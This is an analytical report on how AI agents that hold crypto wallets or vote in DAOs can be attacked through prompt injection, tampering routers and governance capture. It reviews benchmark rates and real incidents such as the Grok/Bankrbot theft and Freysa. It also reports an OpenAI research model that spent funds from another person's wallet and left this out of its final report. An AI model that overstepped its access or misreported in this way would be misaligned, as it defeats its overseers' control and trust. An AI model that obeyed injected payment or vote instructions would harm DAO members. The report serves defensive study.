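Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker is able to hold a conversation with the model. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco, a network company, attacked 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker rephrased refused requests or escalated gradually. The success rate rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% in conversation for GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Only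 three models, all Amazon's, resisted attacks better in conversation. Many of the attacks seem to have been jailbreaks meant to elicit forbidden content, so the exact rates may not carry over to payments. The results are still a reason to have a grants agent read each application once instead of interviewing the applicant.

Attackers who know how a published defence works can design new attacks to bypass it, so its success against old attacks usually overstates the protection it gives.

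### What repeated attempts add

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Readers can compare results from tests that allow many attempts with this kind of calculation. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from the cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.

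| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

In every case, the measured success rate is lower than it would be if attempts were independent, and the difference is largest when there are many attempts. If attempts on Opus 4.6 had been independent, the attackers' success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but reaching that rate took 200.

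The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always works on one of a hundred DAOs with AI treasurers and never works on the other ninety-nine, the average success rate is 1%, and an attacker who tries a hundred times against one randomly chosen DAO still has only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. More generally, if the chance of success *q* differs between targets, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − E[(1 − *q*)ⁿ], where E means the average over targets. This is never larger than the result of the simple formula, 1 − (1 − E[*q*])ⁿ, and it is smaller whenever *q* differs between targets and the attacker tries more than once.

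So the simple formula overstates how quickly repeated attempts succeed against an average target. But the same dependence makes a success more damaging, because a text that has worked once will probably work again, on the next payment or at another DAO that uses the same model in the same way. A DAO's one agent may also be easier to attack than average, and an attacker can find out by trying.

The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. If a grants programme returns scores or explains its rejections, each failure helps the applicant write a better attack, so the chance of success can rise with each attempt. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure this effect.

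Attacks can be profitable even at the lowest success rates in the table. If each attempt cost $1, the price of Gal's rewording, 15 attempts against a model like Opus 5 would cost $15 and have a 2% chance of success, so an attacker would break even on a prize of $750. The real cost is probably higher, because people with experience of breaking models devised the benchmark's attacks. But even at $100 per attempt, the break-even prize would still be only $75,000.

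### Twenty episodes with a wallet

The best evidence on current models with a wallet comes from a small test in *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026), a paper mainly about a guard that checks an agent's transactions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku, from Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line, each operated a wallet on a simulated blockchain. Both attempted the same ten tasks, six of which contained an injection, for a total of 20 episodes.

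| What the attacker planted | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice with a false payment address | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| A promotion for a fake trading pool | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| A demand for a fee, in the output of a price tool | Traded without paying the fee | Declined the whole task |
| A token giveaway designed to empty the wallet | Declined | Tried to take part |
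| A governance post asking for ownership of the treasury vault | Declined | Tried to comply |
| A fake bridge, in technical documentation | Proposed a deposit | Proposed a deposit |

Most of the injections failed because the agents did not follow them. Opus 5.5 followed one of the six, and Haiku followed three. A safety filter in the software that ran Haiku blocked its attempts to join the giveaway and hand over the vault before either became a proposed transaction. Ghosh's guard refused both deposits into the fake bridge.

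Six trials are too few to establish a rate. With one success in six, a standard confidence interval for the true rate runs from 3% to 56%. Ghosh also told the models, truthfully, that they were working on a research testbed, which may have made them more careful than they would be with real money. The evidence of what Haiku attempted comes from the model's own report.

A bridge moves tokens from one blockchain to another, and users normally send it tokens without getting anything back on the first blockchain. A deposit into the fake bridge therefore looked the same as a deposit into a real one. The attack gave the models a false claim about who controlled a contract, with no suspicious command to reject, so it was closer to ordinary fraud than the other attacks in the table. An AI that separated instructions from data perfectly could still have made the deposit. To avoid it, the AI would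 have had to check the contract's address against a source the attacker could not edit.

The governance post is the closest of the six to a DAO's daily work, and in that case only the cheaper model tried to hand over the vault. A DAO with thousands of posts to read has a reason to use a cheaper model.

### Models that judge and summarise

Most of these tests count actions, such as a payment or a changed vote. But an attacker who targets an AI that scores grant applications only needs it to give an eight instead of a six. Scoring is the AI's normal task, so a classifier that looks for dangerous actions would not detect the change.

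The closest measurements therefore come from tests of AI reviewers, and some of these found much higher rates than the system cards report. Most leading models, for example, obeyed ICML's hidden text 80% of the time or more. Those models were older than Opus 5, but age may not explain the whole difference. ICML's text asked only for two harmless phrases, so a model that obeyed it was not visibly acting against its user. A hidden request to empty a wallet is easier to recognise as an attack, and a hidden request for a good score probably falls in between. Lin found that requests for a good score had no effect once the user asked for critical comments, which suggests that the user's own instructions matter a lot.

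Ghosh also tested an AI judge without planted instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a user's task and an agent's proposed transactions, with known addresses labeled, and had to allow or deny the transactions. It stopped 58.3% of the attacks in 60 harmful scenarios. These included all five attacks in which someone planned to trade just ahead of a large swap and worsen its price, because the judge detected that the swap set no minimum output. The other checks missed that risk before signing. But the judge allowed all the deposits into the fake bridge.

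In a second round, the judge also received a simulation of what each transaction would do, but its overall score did not rise. It caught all five attacks that used a fake trading pool, up from one, and passed 98% of honest scenarios, up from 85%. But it missed all five attacks in which the attacker altered a contract after the simulation had run, three of which it had stopped without the simulation. The harmless simulation results had made the judge more likely to approve these transactions. A DAO that uses one AI to check another's payments could be misled in the same way, particularly if the applicant can influence the evidence that the checker sees.

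Attacks on summaries are harder to measure because they can partly succeed. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports experiments on consensus statements that used opinions from a 2023 deliberation in the United Kingdom and simulated attackers with different styles of persuasion. The effect of the attacks varied with the style and the balance of opinion. The defence combined a detector for injected text, a structured record of people's opinions, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

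These experiments also found that reasoning made models more robust. Cisco saw the same effect in one case, where switching on reasoning cut the success rate of conversational attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%. But in Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.8 with safeguards, the attack success rate was 0.5% with extended thinking and zero without it. Reasoning gives a model a chance to notice an attack, but it may also make it easier for persuasive text to influence the model.

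Small changes in a score can matter as much as a complete takeover. If a grants programme funded every project that scored at least 7 out of 10, the 1.31 points that Gal's rewording gained from Gemini 3 Flash would raise a project from 5.7 to 7.01 and get it funded. If the budget were fixed, that project would displace an honest applicant, and the payment would look normal.

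## What has happened when AI agents held real money?

In the best-documented theft from an AI agent, on 4 May 2026, somebody took tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on X. The wallet came from Bankr, which lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing to its bot, Bankrbot, in ordinary language. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Nobody at xAI, Grok's developer, managed Grok's wallet.

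### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

Bankr gave wider transfer powers to wallets that held a membership token. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* say the attacker sent one of these tokens to Grok's wallet as a gift, but CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* says the attacker found it already there. On most blockchains, anyone can send a token to any address without the recipient's consent. If the token was a gift, Bankr's design let a stranger widen the powers of somebody else's wallet.

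The attacker then asked Grok to translate a coded message. Grok publicly replied with the translation, an order for Bankrbot to transfer 3 billion DRB, a token traded on the Base network. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens. The attacker moved them to a second wallet and sold them.

Grok was doing ordinary chatbot work when it translated the message. Its post on X moved money because a stranger could influence what Grok posted, and Bankrbot accepted whatever Grok posted as permission to spend. The ElizaOS agent that paid researchers had a similar fault. Better training for Grok would not reliably fix this, because a chatbot that talks to the public will always repeat some of what the public writes.

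In March 2025, exchanges between Bankr's agent and Grok had already produced 17 new tokens, one of which reached a market value of $30 million, and Bankr's developers had cut Grok off, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025). Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of the agent had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, so that one model could not inject instructions into the other. The developers then rewrote the agent and left the rule out. A limit in a smart contract would have survived the rewrite because it would have been separate from the agent.

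After the theft, Bankr put a stronger block on Grok's account and pointed wallet owners to optional controls, including a switch that stops replies on X from triggering transactions. Bankr's documentation also describes allowlists of recipients, according to CryptoSlate. Optional controls do little for a wallet like Grok's, which had no administrator to turn them on.

0xDeployer said that 80% of the money had come back and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. Some reports described the remainder as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from that community, called the whole incident theft and said the attacker had offered to return the 80% only after the community obtained his personal details. If so, the recovery depended on identifying the attacker, and one who hid his identity better might have kept everything.

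### The breach of 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets. It suspended swaps, transfers and token launches, and promised to reimburse all losses. It did not publicly establish how the attacker got in.

The most widely spread explanation came from Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, who wrote that the attacker seemed to have exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. In his post, which the news site The Merkle reproduces, he credits this explanation to a reply from Bankrbot itself. That reply is weak evidence, because Bankrbot is an AI agent that answers questions from the public and nothing suggests that it had investigated the breach.

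The explanation also doesn't explain how a reply from Grok could spend money from 14 other wallets if an X account controls only its own. Bankr had just strengthened its block on Grok, so the attacker would have needed a way around that as well.

The attacker may instead have had the wallets' private keys. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, lost the ether in a wallet tied to an AI assistant project but kept its memecoins. He found no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account, which Bitcoinist took as a hint that the keys had leaked some other way. Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malware. That advice makes most sense if someone may have copied the keys, though a cautious company might give it before knowing the cause.

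The Merkle estimates the loss at $170,000 or more, but its account mixes in details of the theft on 4 May. Bitcoinist reports that Yu Xian found $440,000 in three addresses linked to the attacker, though some of that money may have come from elsewhere. Neither figure is a confirmed total.

A blockchain records that a wallet signed a transfer, but not what the agent read before signing. Investigators need the agent's logs to tell a prompt injection from a stolen key, so a DAO that uses an agent would have to keep attackers from altering those logs.

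### Freysa

Freysa was a game in which people paid to attack an AI agent that held a prize fund. It opened on 22 November 2024 with about $3,000 in the fund. The agent was instructed never to give the money away, and anyone who persuaded it to do so would win the whole fund. Willison, who examined the code, notes in *0xfreysa/agent* that the agent's instructions were public.

The first message cost $10, and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a limit of $4,500. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 70% of the fees went into the prize fund. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa* adds that a timer would start after 1,500 failed attempts. According to ForkLog, if the timer ran out, the last player to write would get 10% of the fund and all the players would share the rest.

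One player won $47,316 before the timer started, after 195 players had sent 482 messages. The winner convinced the model that its function for paying out money was meant for receiving it, so using the function did not seem to break the model's rule against paying out money. That rule was only a sentence in the model's input, and no code outside the model enforced it.

Freysa's job was in one way easier than a treasurer's would be, because it could follow its rule by refusing everyone. A grants agent has to pay some applicants, and an attacker only needs to look like one of them. Freysa's fund was also lost even though its instructions were public, which matters to DAOs that want members to be able to inspect an AI treasurer.

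The game is a poor guide to how often a treasury agent would fail. It ended at the first successful attack, used a model from 2024, and drew players who could attack openly without fear of prosecution.

By the published formula, the game's 482 messages cost about $53,000 altogether, so the players as a group paid more than the winner received. Each attempt became less attractive as the fees rose. At the start, a player paid $10 for a chance at $3,000 and needed a one in 300 chance of success to break even. By the end, a message cost about $450 and the player needed a chance of about one in 105. People kept paying, perhaps because they enjoyed the game.

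A DAO's treasury is already large before anyone attacks it. If each attempt cost $450, an attacker trying to take Arbitrum's $125 million would break even by succeeding about once in 280,000 attempts. A DAO that charged enough to deter such an attacker would drive away almost every honest applicant.

### Losses that had other causes

Some agents have lost money without prompt injection. On 18 March 2025 an attacker broke into the dashboard used by the operators of AIXBT, an agent that posts about crypto markets, and queued two requests that made the agent send out 55.5 ETH, then worth about $106,000. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, by the maker of a tool that checks agents' instructions, argues that this was not really prompt injection, because the attacker had taken over the operators' own controls. Restricting the agent to its operators' instructions would therefore not have prevented the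 loss.

The AI agent Lobstar Wilde lost money through both persuasion and faulty software. Programmer Nik Pash gave it a crypto wallet and told it to turn $50,000 into $1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. In February 2026, a stranger on X asked it for 4 SOL, Solana's currency, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him 52.4 million of its own memecoins. That was a thousand times as many as it intended to send, and they were worth about $250,000 at the time, according to Sikder's (2026) *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*. Pash blamed a tool error that had forced the agent to restart.

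The agent might have chosen to give $250 to a stranger with a sad story even if its software had worked. A limit on each payment would have kept the loss close to $250. The recipient made only about $40,000 because few people wanted to buy the tokens. Other reported losses in thinly traded tokens may also be larger than what the tokens could be sold for.

An agent can also take money on its own initiative. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an incident on 26 June 2026, when an OpenAI research model updating a crypto trading app needed ETH to pay fees on a test network but had no funded wallet. The model looked up recovery phrases that developers had made public (lists of words that can recreate a wallet's keys), checked 362 addresses and spent the balance it found in one. According to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics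 after going rogue to steal crypto*, the model reasoned that the test ETH was worthless and effectively abandoned, and did not mention the spending in its final report.

The money was indeed worthless, and nobody had attacked the model. But a spending limit on the agent's own wallet would not have helped, because the agent used someone else's. In response, OpenAI added safeguards to cut off live internet access in such cases.

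### Tampering between the model and the wallet

An attacker can also change a model's output on its way to the wallet, without tampering with the model itself. Many agents reach their models through a router, a service that passes requests to several AI companies through a single account. Routers can save money, switch models when one is unavailable, and give access where a company does not sell directly. The connections on both sides are encrypted, but the router decrypts the traffic that passes through it. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router holds the full text of every request, reply and tool result while it handles them.

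Suppose a grants agent sends an application to a model through a router. The model assesses it correctly and requests a payment of 5 ETH to the applicant. The router replaces the applicant's address with one belonging to the router's owner, and the agent's software pays that address because it cannot tell the altered request from the original. The model received no planted instruction, so making it perfectly resistant to injection would not have prevented the theft.

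Some routers already tamper with requests in this way. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 paid routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, carried out every tool call (a model's request to use a tool) it returned, and watched for harm. Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into tool calls. In another 17 cases, routers did not visibly tamper with anything but stole and used cloud service credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. One router used a planted private key to take ether, a loss that Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, puts at under $50.

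The nine were about 2% of the sample. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the rate may not apply to large commercial services. The researchers may also have missed some malicious routers, because Crosley reports that one began attacking only after 50 requests and another attacked only certain sessions that ran without human approval.

A much larger loss has been reported but not confirmed. Chaofan Shou, who co-wrote the study, said in a post on X that a router had drained $500,000 from a client's wallet. Frances reproduces the post in an article for Coinspeaker. The study's abstract mentions only the theft from the researchers' own key.

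Human approval might catch an altered payment, but many users switch it off. The researchers set up weakly protected routers as decoys, and 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed through them. In 401 of these, the agent could run commands without human approval.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested 400 malicious changes to replies passing through a router against four coding agents. Without additional protection, none of the agents stopped any of them. Allowlists and review by a second model helped but did not stop every change. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that allowed only approved sources and software packages. It blocked every ordinary attack, but an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time.

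Liu and colleagues propose that AI companies cryptographically sign each reply, so that the agent can check the signature before acting. They found no major company that did this. The zero-knowledge proofs that Buterin discussed could also expose an altered reply, but they would take far more computation. Neither method would stop a router from copying a private key that passed through it.

A DAO can avoid outside routers by connecting directly to the AI company or by running an open-weight model itself, though the open models in the Gray Swan tests were generally easier to manipulate. Running its own router software would not remove the risk either. Fu and colleagues note that in March 2026 attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, that collected credentials and wallets.

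### Why no DAO treasury appears on the list

As of early December 2026, no injection is publicly known to have emptied a DAO's treasury or decided a binding governance vote. Thieves do attack DAO votes by other means. In October 2026, an attacker won control of Hifi Finance's DAO through a vote, and about $1 million in collateral then moved, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*. There is no report that an AI voter was involved.

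The simplest explanation is that few agents have the necessary power. The security company Zealynx gives as examples Olas's Governatooorr, an agent that handles governance proposals autonomously, and a treasury run by ai16z, the project behind ElizaOS, with an AI persona as its public face. Most of the known thefts were from the wallets of individuals and small projects.

Thieves have also had richer targets than AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that the analytics firm TRM Labs counted 207 crypto hacks in six months, with losses of about $972 million, an average of $4.7 million each. In May 2026, when both Bankr incidents happened, the security firm Halborn counted twelve hacks of more than $1 million in decentralised finance. The theft from Grok's wallet was too small to be included. A DAO that gave an agent control of $100 million would be a far more attractive target than any agent attacked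 so far.

Some manipulation may also have gone unnoticed. People complain when their wallets are stolen, but a grant that an AI scored too highly looks like any other grant. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that AI treasurers would be safe.

The table includes one more loss, from Grok's wallet in March 2025. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* traces the report of this loss to a single news site and finds no technical explanation from Bankr.

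| Date and case | Authority the agent held | Boundary that failed | Loss | Recovery | Certainty about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Freysa | Paying out the whole prize fund | The ban on paying existed only in the model's instructions | $47,316 | None; the winner kept the prize | High; the code was public |
| March 2025, Grok's wallet | Transfers from one wallet | Unknown | About $330,000 | None reported | Low |
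| March 2025, AIXBT | Transfers from its own wallet | Access to the operators' dashboard | 55.5 ETH, about $106,000 | None reported | Fairly high |
| February 2026, Lobstar Wilde | Trading and transfers from its own wallet | No effective limit on the size of a gift | About $250,000 on paper | None reported | Fairly high; the exact software fault is unclear |
| April 2026, router study | Use of a planted test key | The router could read the key | Under $50 | None reported | High |
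| 4 May 2026, Grok and Bankrbot | Transfers from Grok's wallet | Bankrbot accepted Grok's public reply as the owner's order | $150,000–200,000 | About 80% | High; Bankr's founder explained it |
| 19 May 2026, 14 Bankr wallets | Trades and transfers for users | Unknown; perhaps trust between bots, perhaps exposed keys | Unconfirmed; estimates from $170,000 to $440,000 | Bankr promised full reimbursement | Low |
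| June 2026, OpenAI research model | Internet access, but no funded wallet | The model used another account without permission | Test ETH with no real value | None reported | High; OpenAI published its own account |

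## Would AI voters do better than the people who govern now?

The attacker won control of Hifi Finance's DAO through a vote. DAOs run by people have lost money this way for years, often because few members vote. Supporters of AI delegates argue such thefts would be harder with software that reads every proposal and always votes. Whether they are right depends on how badly human voters perform and how easily strangers can deceive a model.

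### Why DAOs want help with voting

Shreves reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that average turnout in most DAOs is below 10–20%, and that less than 1% of token holders often control 90% of the votes. In March 2025, Dune's *Arbitrum DAO* counted about 240,000 Arbitrum delegates with a total of 320 million votes. That was roughly 7% of the 4.3 billion ARB eligible for voting, based on Goverland's figure for April 2025.

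Most of those delegates have almost no voting power. Event Horizon (2024), a team that tries to bring small holders into DAO votes, estimated in its forum updates that only about 280 of Arbitrum's roughly 3,000 active voters held at least 1,000 ARB, then worth around $500. Someone with $500 of tokens cannot change a result, and they would have to follow weeks of forum argument on half a dozen proposals at once to vote well.

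Voting on DAO proposals is a lot of work, even for professionals. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 proposals from eight large DAOs, including Uniswap, Aave and Arbitrum. Balancer, a trading protocol, accounted for 890 of them. Nearly a quarter of the proposals adjusted technical settings, such as how much users can borrow against their collateral. A quarter of the votes had ten or fewer voters.

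People who do vote mostly approve the proposals put to them. In *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026) studied 127,281 proposals on Snapshot, a website where DAOs hold polls. The option that a proposal's author voted for received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than the other options did. The author's own tokens account for about a third of that gap. The rest may partly reflect proposals that deserved to win, but it also fits the habit that Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call herding in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*. In interviews for earlier research, DAO members described voting with influential people to protect their own reputations, because votes are public.

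### The price of a takeover

Low turnout makes a DAO cheaper to take over. If 15% of its tokens vote, an attacker who buys from existing voters needs just over 7.5% of the supply for a majority, because each purchase also takes a vote away from the opposition. (Shreves gives 7.65%, which is 51% of the 15%.) An attacker who buys from holders who never vote needs just over 15%, because the existing voters can all still oppose him.

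Usually some of the existing voters won't oppose the attacker. If they hold a share *v* of the supply and a fraction *s* of them take his side, he wins once his own share exceeds (1 − 2*s*)*v*. With *v* at 15% and a third of those voters on his side, he needs just over 5% of the supply. Fábrega and colleagues give an example with much higher turnout. Half of all tokens vote, including the attacker's, and the other voters favour a proposal by two to one. An attacker with 12.6% of the supply can still defeat it.

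When turnout is low, a quorum makes an attack more expensive because the attacker must bring enough tokens to reach it. It also blocks honest proposals, which is why Arbitrum's delegates worry about it constantly. A DAO that notices an attack can also mobilize members who don't normally vote.

In February 2022, a user of Build Finance, a DAO that funded new ventures, collected enough of its BUILD tokens to propose that he be allowed to issue new ones. The proposal failed, which gave members some warning, but he tried again and it passed. He then created more than a billion BUILD, sold off the DAO's holdings and made about 160 ETH, worth $470,000 at the time. He laundered the money through services that mix many people's coins together, and nobody could persuade him to return it.

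Two months later, a much larger attack used borrowed votes against Beanstalk, a protocol that issued a token meant to stay at one dollar. The attacker took out flash loans, which let anyone borrow without collateral if they repay within the same transaction. With about $1 billion of borrowed assets, he obtained more than two-thirds of the votes, approved a proposal he had submitted the day before, drained the protocol and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. Arbitrum's rules prevent this version of the attack because the contract records holdings at a set moment before voting starts, when a borrower who must repay within one transaction would hold nothing.

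Renting votes can be even cheaper. In May 2025, LobbyFi, which sells the votes of Arbitrum token holders without selling their tokens, offered its whole bloc of votes on one proposal for 2.5 ETH, or 0.1% of the value of the tokens behind them. Bringing in more small voters might not solve this, since Fábrega and colleagues prove in their model of DAO voting that the risk of systematic bribery rises as a DAO becomes more decentralized.

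AI voters could help by voting against an attacker, which makes a majority more expensive to buy, and by reading proposals that humans skip. Beanstalk's members had a day to inspect the attacker's proposal. Ballandies and colleagues cite research in which AI flags proposals whose code differs from their written description, which an AI can do without having any votes.

### DAO-AI's agreement with human voters

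Xia and colleagues call DAO-AI the most systematic evaluation of AI voting to date. Capponi and colleagues built its voter on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each past proposal, the software collected the text and options, the results of similar proposals, the tone of the forum discussion, how the voting had developed, and data on the DAO's token price and deposits. It put this material into a prompt with an instruction to choose whichever option would most increase the DAO's long-term growth. The prompt described the running tally as only one piece of evidence, and the model was free to depart from it. The model returned one option and a written justification.

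The model's choice matched the final result on 92.5% of proposals. People who had voted at least five times were on the winning side 76.6% of the time, on average. The rates varied a great deal by type of proposal.

| Proposals | Number | Humans agreed with the result | DAO-AI agreed with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, calling for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Binary, not calling for a change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
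| Several options, calling for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, not calling for a change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |
| Contested (winning side had 60% of votes or less) | 156 | Not given | 54.2% |

The contested proposals also appear in the other rows. Averaging the human rates in the first four rows, weighted by number of proposals, gives 88.1%, and the same calculation gives the AI's 92.5%. Compared this way, the AI leads by about four points instead of sixteen. The 76.6% figure counts every voter equally, so proposals that drew thousands of voters, perhaps because they were disputed, probably weigh more heavily in it.

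Agreement was easy because most votes were one-sided, with the winning option holding 99% of the voting power on the median proposal. Balietti and colleagues' results suggest that a program that copied each proposal author's choice would also agree with most outcomes, and Capponi and colleagues do not compare their agent with any such rule. On the 118 contested proposals with two options, the agent matched the result 58.1% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance in such a small sample.

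In the contested cases, the agent's choice matched that of 66.8% of individual voters on average, but only 45.3% of the voting power, so it tended to side with the larger number of people against the larger holders. A DAO might or might not welcome that, depending on whether it wants an AI to represent its members equally or in proportion to their holdings.

### Why agreement is a poor test

The test counts a vote as a success if it matches the outcome, even when the outcome is a bad decision. For example, if DAO-AI had voted for the proposal that handed Build Finance to its attacker, the test would have counted that vote as one. A voter who always joins the winning side adds nothing to a DAO's decisions, and an independent voter would be most useful when the majority is about to make a mistake.

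Capponi and colleagues looked at token prices for evidence of the quality of each vote. For most types of proposal, the token's price rose in the days around the decision in 46–52% of cases where the AI backed the winning policy or an alternative, and in 46–48% of cases for the options people adopted. They take this as a sign that the AI's choices make economic sense. But the AI and the human voters chose the same option on more than nine proposals in ten, so the price results would be similar anyway. The AI did worse in the smallest group, proposals with several options and no call for change. There, the price rose 32% of the time after the AI's choices and 47% after the adopted ones. Price movements over three days are also a weak measure of a decision about, say, a year's funding.

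The model could see forum posts and running tallies, and a voter who knows that 95% of the votes so far are in favour can predict the result without understanding the proposal. Capponi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only the information available at the start: the proposal, its author's reputation and similar past cases. Agreement fell only slightly, to 91.7%, and the agent changed its vote on 134 proposals. So the agent wasn't merely copying the tally, and most of the results were predictable from the proposals themselves. Some of the results may also have been in the model's training data, though, since Snapshot's records are public.

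Forum posts matter more for security than for the score, because anyone can write them. The software also counted favourable and unfavourable comments, and one person with fifty accounts could skew that count. The study included no adversary and lists adversarial prompts as future work. Its proposals came from a period when nobody had a reason to write for an AI reader. Patlan and colleagues' attacks often succeeded against GPT-4o mini, so the agent's 92.5% agreement rate on undisturbed proposals does not indicate how it would vote once attackers knew it was reading.

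### Event Horizon's agents on Arbitrum

Arbitrum has tried AI voters with real voting power, though its DAO had not approved this. Tally's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) records a proposal from 27 August 2024 to delegate 7 million ARB from the treasury to a pool run by Event Horizon. The DAO passed it, and the one-year delegation began in September.

The pool was for human voters. Under *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool*, anyone could get a free pass to vote on how the pool should vote, subject to a check against Sybil attacks. The pool then cast all 7 million of its votes for whichever side won. Each voter had more power when fewer people took part, which Event Horizon hoped would draw people in. The internal vote closed 24 hours before Arbitrum's, which gave a five-person committee time to overrule the result if three members agreed.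 The DAO kept control of the tokens and could take them back.

Event Horizon had projected more than 2,600 voters, but an average of only 10 to 15 voted on each proposal in the first six months, and one delegate noted that many of them were already delegates elsewhere. When 16 people voted, a majority of nine could direct 7 million votes. In early 2025, somebody exploited the weak identity check and used false identities in a vote with about 30 participants. Event Horizon attributed this to a troll.

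Event Horizon then moved all voting to AI agents, an early form of the personal voting agents that Buterin later proposed. Each user spent about two minutes answering a few questions. From then on, an agent read proposals and forum discussions, voted for that user, and gave reasons for its votes. The number of voters rose from about 10 to 150 in two weeks. Event Horizon argued that users had always wanted to be heard but did not want to do the work, and that it made no difference who cast the vote.

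Event Horizon also presented the agents as a defence against false identities. Anyone who wanted to vote by hand now had to ask an agent to do it, so Event Horizon could inspect the conversations for signs that one person was running many agents, track internet addresses and freeze suspicious groups. The team accepted that this made the pool more centralized. Agents would also keep voting indefinitely once their owners had set them up. Event Horizon counted this as protection because an attacker would need more agents to outnumber the honest ones. But it would also treat continued use as a sign that owners were satisfied, and it is hard to tell a satisfied owner from one who has forgotten about their agent. One user reported that every attempt to override an agent's vote had failed.

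Several delegates were angry that nobody had asked the DAO. One called the change "simply unacceptable" and argued that the low turnout instead showed that ordinary users weren't interested even when they could influence 7 million votes. Event Horizon offered to abstain from close votes that its pool would probably decide.

On 22 May 2025, L2BEAT, a research group and Arbitrum delegate, put its *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* to the DAO. The choices were to leave the 7 million ARB in place, cut it to 100,000, or take it all back. L2BEAT thought the move to AI was promising but wanted the experiment to continue at a size that could not swing a vote. Event Horizon supported the proposal.

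Most of the objections concerned consent. Curia, a delegate that wanted to withdraw everything, pointed out that nobody had approved the new purpose. In the discussion of L2BEAT's proposal, SEEDGov asked who controlled the 187 active agents, given that only 18 people had voted in December. A few delegates preferred to keep the AI votes because Arbitrum was about to vote on lowering the quorum for its most important decisions by some 25 million ARB, and removing 7 million reliable votes would cancel more than a quarter of the benefit. One of them later changed his mind, partly because he thought agents were too easy to fool.

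Event Horizon's own pool voted to cut its delegation from 7 million ARB to 100,000, with 189 votes for the cut, 25 for keeping the 7 million, three for ending the delegation and one abstention. The record does not show how many of these votes followed a specific instruction from a person. The cut was also the most popular option in the DAO's poll, and a later update in the same thread reports that the signers who held the tokens had started to return 6.9 million ARB to the treasury. According to Shreves, the DAO let the delegation lapse when its year ended, around September 2025.

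(Shreves also writes that more than 200 agents handled over $204 million in votes. Event Horizon had reported the $204 million in October 2024, before it had any agents, and the figure adds up the voting power used in many votes and several DAOs.)

There is no report of anyone planting instructions for these agents, but delegates raised the possibility while discussing Event Horizon's next plan, which would have added AI scoring of grant applications. In *Agentic Governance Initiative*, one delegate warned that nobody yet knew all the ways to attack a language model. Another named prompt injection and asked for audits and a way to override votes. The trial ended before anybody tested either concern. It did show that AI can raise the number of votes cast without getting many more people to pay attention.

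### NEAR's plan for AI delegates

NEAR, another blockchain, planned to hand authority to AI in stages. According to Shreves, it would start with AI assistants that help people vote, then move to AI delegates that cast votes themselves, and eventually to an AI chief executive. The step from assistants to delegates is a move from the lower rungs of the ladder to the fourth.

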